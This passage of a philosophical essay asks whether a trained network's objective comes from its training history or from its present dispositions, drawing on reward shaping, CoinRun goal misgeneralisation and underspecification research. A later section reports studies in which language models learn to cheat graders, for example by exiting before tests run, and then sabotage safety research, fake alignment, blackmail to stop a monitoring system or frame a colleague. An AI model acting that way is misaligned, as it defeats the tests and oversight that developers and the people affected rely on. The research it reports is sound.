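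*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) similarly reports that the boundary learned for an invented token followed the token more than its meaning in context. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that suppressed behaviour returns more often when a prompt puts the model into an internal state like the one during training. This evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models. If it holds up, though, two prompts that look alike to a person may be different conditions for the network.

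Researchers learned that the verb mattered by training with both versions and comparing how the models behaved. An etiologist who uses such comparisons to include only the details of a history that made a difference to the result is relying on dispositions to decide how to describe that history.

The alternative is to use the complete training record, since the starting weights plus all the updates add up to the final weights. But this record is a list of changes to numbers, and it doesn't separate the effects that training selected for from those that came along with them. To name an objective, an etiologist needs a coarser description. The experiments show that several are available, and that the same answer can count as a success under one and a failure under another.

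### Different rewards, same behaviour

The dispositionalist doesn't have to choose a description of the past, but has to get from what an agent does to what it aims at. Reinforcement learning usually writes an aim as a reward function. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that one can change such a function drastically without changing which behaviour is best. Give each position $x$ a number $\Phi(x)$, called its potential, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, be the discount that makes later rewards count for less. For each move from $x$ to $x'$, replace the reward $R$ with

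$$R'(x,x') = R(x,x') + \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$$

When the discounted rewards of a whole run are added up, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels. Only the potential of the starting position remains, provided that the potentials are bounded and the position where a run ends has potential zero:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_t - \Phi(x_0)$$

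Every way of behaving from the same start therefore loses the same amount, and the best one is still the best.

Suppose reaching the exit earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 2 at the start, 5 at the junction, 100 under a lamp in a side passage, and 0 at the exit.

| Route | Original total | New rewards, step by step | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, junction, exit | 0.9 | 2.5, −4 | −1.1 |
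| Start, junction, lamp, exit | 0.81 | 2.5, 85, −99 | −1.19 |
| Start, junction, lamp, stay there | 0 | 2.5, 85, then −10 at every step | −2 |

Going straight to the exit is still best under the new function. The function gives a reward of 85 for stepping under the lamp, but the penalties for staying there or leaving outweigh it. Someone who saw only the 85 would think the function described an agent whose objective was to reach the lamp.

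The extra terms must have this form to be harmless in every environment. Abel and Ho give the example of a marathon runner who rewards herself for beating the previous day's time. Unless she also penalises slipping back, she earns the most reward by repeatedly slowing down and then improving. They regard a reward function as a notation for preferences among ways of behaving, so functions that rank those ways identically can mean the same thing. On that view, this kind of non-uniqueness is only a small problem for the dispositionalist.

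Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann described a more troublesome kind in "Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" (2018). They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The corridor agent could combine a reward of 1 for lamps with a planner that picks the highest-scoring route, or a reward of −1 for lamps with a planner that picks the lowest-scoring route. It could also combine a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that produces the agent's usual steps regardless of reward. All three pairs fit every step in every corridor. Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because such odd pairs can be almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

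A dispositionalist can dismiss the reversed pair in much the same way as the shaped reward. If the objective is the outcome the agent tends to bring about, then it is reaching lamps under both descriptions, whatever the sign of the score. Mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose the figure walks past lamps behind frosted glass. It may want to reach all lamps and fail to recognise these, or it may want only lamps behind clear glass and be acting perfectly. Its steps fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires an assumption about how competent the agent is.

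### How far tests and internal structure narrow the field

Wider tests can separate any two objectives that would lead to different steps somewhere, provided that someone builds the right corridor. Moving the lamp separated it from the exit in this way, and researchers did the same with the coin in the video game CoinRun. The number of corridors needed can be large. Suppose the lamps in training were always lit, round, yellow and above head height. If the agent approaches an object only when it has certain of these properties, four tests, each removing one property, are enough to identify them. But if its rule could be any rule about the four, there are 16 combinations to test and $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible rules. With 20 properties, there are more than a million combinations.

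"Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning" (Skalse et al., 2023) works out what various kinds of evidence leave open about an agent's reward. An agent that picks better options more often, but not always, reveals more about its reward than one that always picks the best, because its frequencies show how much better one option is than another. Shaped rewards still fit the evidence equally well. So do rewards that differ only in how they divide a fixed average among the possible results of a move. Suppose a trapdoor drops the agent to the left or the right with equal probability. A reward of 1 only for landing on the left makes stepping on the trapdoor as attractive as a reward of 1 only for landing on the right. If engineers changed the trapdoor so that it usually dropped the agent to the left, the two rewards would lead to different behaviour.

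Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch showed in 2021 that observing an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discounts, can determine its reward function up to a constant. Their result assumes that the reward depends only on the agent's position and chosen action, and that the researcher already knows how the agent turns rewards into choices. The second assumption sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed in 2024 that when agents discount the future by something other than a fixed factor per step, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough even to work out which policy would be best for them.

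These results also assume that the agent pursues its own objective well in each environment. A network with frozen weights may just repeat what worked in training, as the corridor agent might after someone swapped its controls. Its behaviour in the second environment would then be weak evidence about any reward.

Internal structure can exclude some of the explanations that behaviour leaves open. If engineers find that the network scores several routes and takes the best, they can reject the planner that ignores rewards. If they raise the activity of the brightness group while the figure faces a blank wall, and it walks up to the wall, they learn that this signal guides its choices. If frosted glass keeps the group inactive, that would suggest the agent fails to detect those lamps, though a network with no interest in them could look the same. The sign of an internal score also remains ambiguous.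 In networks with a common type of neuron, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a neuron leaves all the outputs unchanged, so a score that is high near lamps can become low near them without any change in behaviour.

Even complete knowledge may not pick out a single objective. In the model with two signals, anyone can calculate every response from the weights, which are 0.5 for the exit signal and 1.5 for the lamp signal. With no lamp in view, the network turns towards the exit 62 per cent of the time. When the lamp and the exit are on opposite sides, it is more likely to turn towards the lamp only if the lamp's signal is more than a third as strong as the exit's. Its dispositions are a trade-off between the two signals, and "reaching lamps" is a fair summary of them only when the lamps are bright.

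## Whether a network that generalises wrongly has malfunctioned or has another goal

Real networks sometimes behave like the corridor agent, which passes the exit and walks to a misplaced lamp. Machine-learning researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that a network in new conditions competently pursues a goal other than the one rewarded in training. The term already favours the dispositional account, because it implies that the network has a goal of its own.

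### CoinRun

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't practised on. In each level, a figure starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A run ends when the figure collects the coin, dies or uses up 1,000 time steps.

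In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels of a game. The network controlled a figure that earned 10 points for reaching a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the networks with the coin in a random place that the figure could reach. The figure still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

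A character that ignores coins will still run into some of them, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a network would miss an invisible coin. Their networks missed the visible coin less often than that, so it may have had some influence. Later repetitions found little sign of this influence. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a network on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected the coin in 59.1 per cent of them. A simple program that only moved right and sometimes jumped collected it in 55.5 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think the network did slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters and getting stuck. They were promoting their own remedy for the problem, but Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also found that networks earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

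When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the networks went for misplaced coins much more reliably, and randomising more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level, and their networks could then collect coins anywhere.

"Reaching the right-hand end" is also only one description of what the original networks did. To find out whether the figure was heading for the end wall or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The figure ran through it all 114 times it got there. The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come. The training procedure used this estimate to judge the moves. The estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. The moves therefore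 suggest a goal of going right, while the critic's estimates suggest a goal of reaching the wall, and neither clearly suggests a goal of getting the coin.

### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues describe another case, using an agent that a different team had trained. The agent moves around a simulated landscape and earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from run to run. It loses reward for visiting the wrong sphere. In training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, so following the bot was an easy way to learn the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a very bad order. The agent followed the anti-expert and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included its own past reward, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

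The same agent failed quite differently when the researchers turned its view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.

They also trained agents to collect apples on a grid where monsters chased them. Agents gained a point for each apple and lost one for running into a monster. A shield earned no points, but it destroyed the next monster the agent ran into. One agent trained in runs of only 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present. In test runs of 200 steps, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour lay between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present.

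### How a failure can be competent

On the etiological account, the CoinRun network's function is to reach the coin, because reaching coins earned the reward that shaped its weights, and it fails when it runs past one. But the usual examples of malfunction are damaged organs, and a heart that can't pump doesn't skilfully do something else, as the network does.

Langosco and colleagues found a way to measure this difference. They compared two explanations of a path through a small grid. Either an agent was heading for a particular square, with occasional mistakes, or a "device" was choosing each move according to the kind of square in front of it. If the two explanations start out equally likely, the probability that an agent produced the path $\tau$ is

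$$p(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

where the terms on the right are the probabilities that the two explanations give to that path. For paths that led directly to where the goal used to be, the result was 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random unless they came across a familiar route, it was 0.07. The researchers constructed these paths to imitate the two kinds of failure, so the result shows that the measure can tell them apart, not how often trained networks fail in either way.

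An etiologist might explain the difference by distinguishing damaged parts from sound parts in unusual surroundings. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea. On a beach beside a lit road, they may crawl inland towards the lights, even though nothing in them is broken. The CoinRun network is also undamaged, since moving the coin didn't change its weights. But this can't be the whole explanation, because turning the other agent's view upside down didn't change its weights either, and that agent got stuck.

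A network's failure looks competent when the early steps by which it used to succeed still work and a later one doesn't. Training strengthened following the bot because following it led to the right spheres. With the anti-expert, the agent can still follow, but following no longer leads to reward. With its view upside down, it can't even follow. An etiologist can use this explanation, because selection history explains why the network performs each step. The CoinRun network, for example, runs right and jumps over monsters because doing so used to bring the figure to coins.

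So the etiological account can explain why a failure is competent and directed, but it can't treat "reaching the coin" as what directs the figure. To predict where the figure will go, one has to know which of the steps the network still carries out, and the coin plays no part in the prediction.

Calling both kinds of failure malfunctions could also mislead someone who wants to repair the network. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a network that plans by using a model to predict the results of its actions and estimating how valuable those results are. Improving the model helps if the network fails because its predictions are poor. But if its estimates of value are biased, a better model may make matters worse, because the network then pursues the wrong results more effectively.

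Directed failures can be surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 networks to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the networks had a second stage of training with a different object. Brown and Young then tested every network on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. In most pairs, training had never rewarded reaching either object. Even so, the researchers could give each object a score such that the probability of choosing A over B was roughly

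$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{score}_A-\text{score}_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 per cent of the others. If the networks had simply broken down outside their training conditions, their choices would not have been this consistent across pairs.

Some preference for features of the first object also remained after the second stage. Suppose a network was rewarded first for reaching diamonds and later for reaching crosses, and it now moves to a diamond. The network has failed if only recent selection fixes its function, as Peter Godfrey-Smith's principle suggests, but it has performed an older function if the earlier stage counts too. Its movement is equally goal-directed either way, so an etiologist can't use that to decide whether moving to the diamond was a mistake.

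### Whether anything went wrong on the dispositional account

On the dispositional account, the CoinRun network's objective is to get to the right, and it usually succeeds. It can fail, for example when a monster kills the figure, or when the figure stays on the left and never gets past the monsters, as in a level shown by Armstrong and colleagues. But running past the coin isn't a failure on this account.

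A dispositionalist who wants to call the behaviour an error without mentioning the designers might point to a conflict inside the network. The critic's estimate peaks at the wall, yet the figure runs through the wall when it can, leaving the position with the highest estimate. But this is the wrong error, because the critic's estimate doesn't clearly favour the coin. The critic also doesn't choose the moves.

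The sphere-visiting agent receives its past rewards as an input, so its response to penalties offers another possible test of malfunction. If it normally changed course after a penalty, continuing to follow the anti-expert would be a malfunction judged against its usual behaviour. But it keeps following as the penalties mount, so it shows no disposition to stop in response to them. We can call the penalties a sign of error only by appealing to their role in training or to the designers' purpose for them.

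Researchers define goal misgeneralisation using both the network's present behaviour and a standard that does not come from that behaviour. Langosco and colleagues require the network to act as though it had a goal and to earn little reward in the new conditions. Shah and colleagues require its behaviour to fit a goal other than the intended one. They also require the network to be capable of achieving the intended goal, roughly in the sense that a little further tuning would be enough, which excludes networks that lack the necessary skill.

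A dispositionalist can accept these definitions by taking "wrong" to mean unsuited to someone's purposes. On this view, the CoinRun network isn't defective, but it is the wrong network for a person who wants coins. This position is consistent, and it is probably all an engineer needs when deciding whether to use the network. However, a dispositionalist who takes it has to give up the claim that the network itself ought to have stopped at the coin.

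### Three standards of error

People who say that a network went wrong may be comparing its behaviour with what training rewarded, with what its designers wanted, or with what the network now pursues. Shah and colleagues distinguish in much the same way between design, ideal and revealed objectives. Designers can write a reward that doesn't match their wishes, which researchers call misspecification. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, stress that a network may learn a different goal even if its designers specify theirs perfectly. In CoinRun, for example, the reward was for collecting the coin, which was also the intended task.

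Even in CoinRun, we have to be careful about saying what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues set up their experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, so they hoped to see the network run past the coin. That result would have disappointed an imagined designer who wanted coins. The etiologist avoids this difficulty because reaching the coin earned the reward regardless of what the experimenters hoped.

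All three standards differ in a variation on the case of the mistyped fountain, in which a lamp hangs over the fountain in every training corridor. The network learns to walk to the lamp. In a new corridor, the exit, the fountain and the lamp are all in different places:

| Where the figure stops | By what was rewarded (the fountain) | By what the designer wanted (the exit) | By what the network pursues (the lamp) |
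|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Error | Success | Error |
| Fountain | Success | Error | Error |
| Lamp | Error | Error | Success |

A dispositionalist will judge the figure by whether it reaches the lamp. Etiologists will agree that a figure under the lamp has failed, but they will disagree about where it should have gone. Those who go by what training selected for will say the fountain, and those who go by the engineer's purpose will say the exit.

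### Language models that learn to cheat

The CoinRun and sphere-visiting examples date from 2021 and 2022 and involve small simulated worlds. More recent work looks at language models that learn reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. For example, a model asked to write a program might make it exit before any test runs, so that the grader records a pass. If training rewards this, then on the etiological account a model that cheats this way is doing what training selected it to do, and its only failure is that it didn't do what its developers wanted.

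In "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else such a model does. They taught a model about possible cheats with specially written documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and in other tests it also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, pretended to share its developers' aims and sabotaged AI safety research. The researchers could prevent this wider misbehaviour by preventing the cheating, by adding varied safety training, or by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a form of inoculation prompting.

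Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the main effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hinted at ways to cheat. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was doing so nearly every time within 24 training steps. Misbehaviour elsewhere rose in those runs but not in the others. The researchers measured this misbehaviour with automated conversations and two invented scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system for detecting misaligned AI. In the other, it could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules.

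They also tried to prevent the effect by training the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers. The model's answers then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after the model had learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. A model's statements about cheating are therefore a poor guide to its behaviour after it learns to cheat.

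Other attempts have found much less misbehaviour beyond cheating. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the Anthropic study with openly available models. Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, summarise the result as consistent cheating but inconsistent misalignment, at rates of about 4 to 12 per cent in the best cases. They also trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wider range of coding tasks without telling them about any cheats. Both models learned to cheat and sometimes did so in unfamiliar settings, but they almost never misbehaved on MacDiarmid's six tests, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) likewise reports that two OpenAI models trained to cheat scored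 0 per cent on its main misalignment test.

Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive for reward. A model with such a drive should have improved fairly evenly wherever it could cheat. Their models improved a lot on tasks similar to the training tasks, but on other tasks they often tried one trick and stopped. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that longer or better training might have produced something more general. The unevenness matters on the dispositional account, which takes an objective to be an outcome that the behaviour keeps reaching when the surroundings change.

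Similar training doesn't always produce similar dispositions. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after fine-tuning on some exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of a set of new ones when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited the tasks in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent. An etiologist who considers only the fine-tuning would probably assign the two models the same function. A dispositionalist can say that GPT-OSS is more inclined to cheat, though both models are about equally able to.

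The closest equivalent to moving the lamp comes from Apollo Research and OpenAI. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that does what its developers want and a model that does what the grader rewards behave identically whenever the developers and the grader favour the same action. They therefore trained one copy of a model on false documents claiming that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and another copy on documents claiming the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task.

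The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks, and 9 per cent of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. The researchers could change that belief without changing what training had rewarded, so the two are not quite the same.

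All three standards can differ in a real model, as Jose and Stastny's Llama model shows. Training rewarded passing incorrect tests, but a developer who used those tests by mistake would have wanted working programs. When the model blackmails somebody to stop a monitoring system, it neither passes a test nor writes a program, so if it is pursuing a goal, that goal must be something else.

An etiologist could call the blackmail a failure because the model's earlier training had favoured helpful and harmless answers. An etiologist who counts only the final phase can't give that reason, because that phase consisted entirely of programming problems. A dispositionalist can't yet say what outcome the model is after, because the tests measure only how often it misbehaves. To find out, researchers would have to vary the scenario, for instance by making the monitoring system harmless to the model or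 by giving it a way to avoid detection without blackmail, and see which outcome it still tried to bring about. Until then, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that the model has become more disposed to behave badly, not that it has acquired another goal.

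## What training history adds once the weights are known

To find out what the blackmailing Llama model is after, researchers could vary the scenario or examine its training. What they could learn from its training depends on how a network's history is connected to its objective. Diacoumis compared content to strength, which people gain through exercise but which depends on the muscles they have now. If objectives work the same way, a training record is evidence about them but adds nothing once the network's present state is known. Being a widow, however, consists in something that happened in the past, so facts about a woman's present body can't settle whether she is one. If objectives are like that, the training record would add something even once the network's present state is known.

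On the etiological account, a network's history makes its objective what it is, just as a person's history makes her a widow. A more modest claim is that history is evidence about the objective, whatever determines it. Dispositionalists can accept this claim, since training affects what a network is now disposed to do. Several machine-learning researchers have argued that their field should pay more attention to training, and their arguments are easily mistaken for support for the etiological account.

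### Why the history drops out of the prediction

Dispositionalists point out that past updates affect the corridor agent's turns only through its weights, and the same holds for any trained network. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe training in general as a "pipeline" that takes in data and returns a predictor, a function from inputs to outputs. Once the pipeline has returned the predictor, the data can affect an answer only through that function. For an input $x$, an output $y$, weights $\theta$ and a training history $H$, therefore,

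$$P(y\mid x,\theta,H)=P(y\mid x,\theta)$$

Philosophers say that the weights "screen off" the history from the output. If a user describes a model's training in a prompt, the model may answer differently, but that description is part of the input $x$. Predicting the effect of further training can require knowing more than the weights, since many training procedures keep running averages of recent gradients. But those averages are also stored in the computer's memory now.

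An etiologist therefore can't argue that history improves the predictions of someone who has already worked out what the weights do. But the equation doesn't refute the etiological account, because an objective could still be a historical status with no effects of its own, like a banknote's authenticity. To rule that out, a dispositionalist needs the further premise that an objective must affect what a network does, which etiologists reject.

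The equation also doesn't explain why the weights are as they are. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper calling for a science of training, begins with a tennis ball in the air. Its position, velocity and acceleration are enough to predict its flight very accurately, but we can't tell from them who threw the ball or why. Similarly, we can't take the corridor agent's weights as given when we're asking how it came to have them.

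### What history offers someone who can't read the weights

Most people who use a network never see its weights, and they have to average over the weights it might have:

$$P(y\mid x,H)=\sum_{\theta}P(y\mid x,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid H)$$

Suppose a building manager has a large stock of networks. Engineers trained half of them with a lamp over every exit, and 90 per cent of those walk to a misplaced lamp. They trained the other half with lamps in random places, and only 4 per cent of those do. The manager should give a network picked at random a 47 per cent chance of walking to the lamp, and raise that to 90 per cent on learning that it came from the first half. If an engineer then runs the network on images from the new corridor and finds that it walks past the lamp, the chance drops to 0, whichever half it came from.

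However, someone can have the weights without knowing everything that follows from them. They can compute the network's response to any one image, but not to every possible image. *Position* (Glukhov, 2026), a paper on when two models count as the same, points out that tests can show that two models differ but not that they compute the same function. Somebody could modify a model so that it passes every test but still does something new on one particular input.

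A training record can help a tester decide which inputs to try. Dubiński and colleagues trained models with a role-playing instruction, and most of those models gave their name as Hitler only after the researchers restored that instruction. Without the training record, a tester might never think to type the instruction and so might miss the behaviour. The weights already determined how the models would respond, so the record is useful here as evidence about how they respond now.

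### Similar training, different dispositions

The strength of this evidence depends on how much networks with similar histories resemble one another. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on the same data to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small final part that gave the answer, which programmers usually control with a number called the random seed.

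On new examples of the same kind as the training data, the 100 networks were almost equally accurate, and pairs of them agreed on an average of 93.1 per cent of the answers. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs in which the second sentence repeats words from the first but doesn't follow from it. A network that relies on shared words will get these wrong.

| Test | Lowest | Average | Highest |
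|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training data | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| "The doctor visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctor" | 0% | 19% | 66.2% |
| "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", so "The presidents saw the tourists" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| "The senators were helped by the managers", so "The senators helped the managers" | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent on the last three tests. Someone who knew only the data and the training procedure could have predicted that any of the networks would fail on passive sentences, but would have had little idea how a given network would do on the test with the doctor and the lawyer.

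Juneja and colleagues later grouped the 100 networks by whether their weights could be connected by a path that avoided high loss. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that these groups were essentially the same as those based on the networks' scores on the sentences with shared words.

These results limit the evidential claim but don't refute the constitutive one. An etiologist can still say that all 100 networks have the function of giving right answers, however well each performs it. The variation does, however, make it harder to infer a network's present aims from a summary of its training.

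D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. They call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on data like the training data. If these predictors behave differently on other kinds of data, arbitrary choices such as the random seed can determine which behaviour users get. They contrast this with failures that training on the data makes almost inevitable. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. If the doctors knew things that the images didn't show, the most accurate network for those images would have to use the ink.

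A record of the training data is much better evidence about the ink network than about the corridor agent. Engineers could retrain the ink network with another seed and expect the same fault, but the corridor agent's training was underspecified, because heading for exits and heading for lamps earned the same reward. To predict where such an agent will go, one also needs to know which of the two habits the training procedure tends to produce. The most direct way to find out is to train more networks and test them with the lamp moved away from the exit.

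More recent work suggests that random choices made early in training can matter even more than those made during fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pre-trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are. The models never saw the cities' coordinates. They differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data, and their final losses were within 5 per cent of one another.

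Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to work out an angle from the positions of four cities. In each fine-tuning example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere, while the test mixed the two groups. Accuracy on the test ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Pre-training loss did little to identify the best models, since only 2 of the 15 best were among the 27 with the lowest loss. When Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning of seven models with different seeds, the results mostly varied much less across seeds than across models.

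Some effects of training are predictable even when the random seed varies. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning made every model in the study substantially more harmful. For one small Llama model, the harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, so the training history predicted the direction of the change better than its size.

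A training history may also be better evidence about a large model than about a small one, if the following results hold more widely. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes work by Fehlauer and colleagues on models that started from different weights but saw the same data in the same order. The models' predictions became alike early in training, then drifted apart, and later became more alike again, especially in the larger models. Trott found a similar pattern in preferences between phrases such as "I gave him the ball" and "I gave the ball to him". But these comparisons mostly concern fairly ordinary text, where even the BERT networks behaved alike, so they don't show that large models agree in unfamiliar conditions.

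### The same picture from different networks

Networks can also produce the same outputs in different ways internally. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a point's position in the picture and its distance from the centre, and returns the point's colour. Running the network on every point produces the whole picture, which shows everything the network does. Plotting an inner neuron's activations across the same points shows what that neuron contributes.

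The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary program then made the next generation by varying the weights and connections of the networks that produced the chosen pictures. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layers and random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the evolved network's picture of a skull. The two networks' pictures were effectively identical.

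In the evolved network, the left and right halves of the picture were symmetrical from the early layers on, and separate neurons corresponded to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the halves became symmetrical only in the final layer, after 12 layers that Kumar and colleagues describe as patchwork.

Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight altered the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and most changes left the skull recognisable and roughly symmetrical. In the trained network, changes distorted the picture and nearly always broke the symmetry. They chose published examples that were typical but showed each network at its best, and released the full set so others could check. Changing many weights at once in random directions produced the same difference between the two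 networks.

It is less clear which part of the history made the difference. The evolved network came from a search with no target, guided by what people found interesting, while the other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce a fixed picture. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolving networks towards a single fixed target would often cause the same disorder, and they don't blame gradient descent as such. The comparison covers only the skull picture and two others, so its relevance to large models is a conjecture.

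An etiologist might assign the networks different functions. Gradient descent selected the trained network for matching the skull. Picbreeder's visitors had no such target, and someone breeding an egg could switch to a teapot if one began to appear, so selection may have favoured the evolved network's ancestors just because they interested people. But the difference Kumar and colleagues found lies entirely in the present weights. If a network matched the evolved one by chance, changing the same weight would make its skull wink too. Kumar and colleagues call the trained skull an "imposter" because of the network's internal structure, and by that standard the chance copy would be as authentic as the original. Their experiment therefore supports only the evidential claim that knowing how a network arose might help someone guess its internal structure.

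The experiment also shows why the equation needs the weights and not just the outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every input can still change differently when altered or retrained. Yang and Park tested something similar on their city models. They took a model that had fine-tuned well and trained two weak models to imitate its internal activations on ordinary text. When they fine-tuned the weak models and continued the imitation training, accuracy on the mixed cities rose to 28 and 27 per cent. When the weak models imitated the strong model's outputs instead, their predictions became more like its own, but their accuracy stayed at about 7 per cent. What a network would learn next is also a disposition, and its present outputs may not reveal it.

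Pamela Rivière and Sean Trott found a milder mismatch between behaviour and internals in *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025). They studied how small language models that differed only in their random seeds learned to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "friendly lamb" and "marinated lamb". The models improved in much the same way over training, but the layers containing the attention heads that mattered most differed from model to model.

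### The case for studying training itself

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' inner workings, distinguishes studying training to explain how mechanisms arise from using it to learn about the finished model. The second use supports the evidential claim. Explanations of how mechanisms arise address the question that the screening-off equation leaves open, but they don't necessarily explain what the network aims at.

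Naomi Saphra made an early case for this kind of research in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. Europeans once believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was a generous host. Saphra argues that it would have been hard to recognise the bird as a dupe without considering how the cuckoo's role evolved. She uses the story to show how observers can be misled, and makes no claim about what makes something a purpose. Even so, the story seems to favour the etiological account, since a bird is a dupe only if its feeding was supposed to benefit its own chicks.

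Saphra's examples from machine learning are more clearly about evidence. Suppose a language model has similar internal states for words that are close together in the grammar of a sentence. The model might be tracking grammar, or such words might occur together often, as in "football match". She finds grammar more plausible for some models because they learn short phrases first, then more easily learn longer connections that they can build from those phrases. The finished model either tracks grammar or doesn't, and the order of learning helps researchers decide which.

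Saphra also thinks that parts of a network can be vestigial, like the human tailbone. Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, describe a likely example. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of object, and researchers had hoped to understand networks by studying them. In 2021 Leavitt and Morcos found that such neurons damage a network's performance. Two years later, Ranadive and colleagues traced them to an early stage of training. Researchers could establish the damage by studying the finished network, but calling the neurons vestigial is a claim about the past. So "vestigial" has a historical meaning, much as etiologists think "function" does, but it doesn't follow that "objective" has one. The two accounts of function may even agree about these neurons, since they do nothing useful now and recent training presumably didn't depend on them.

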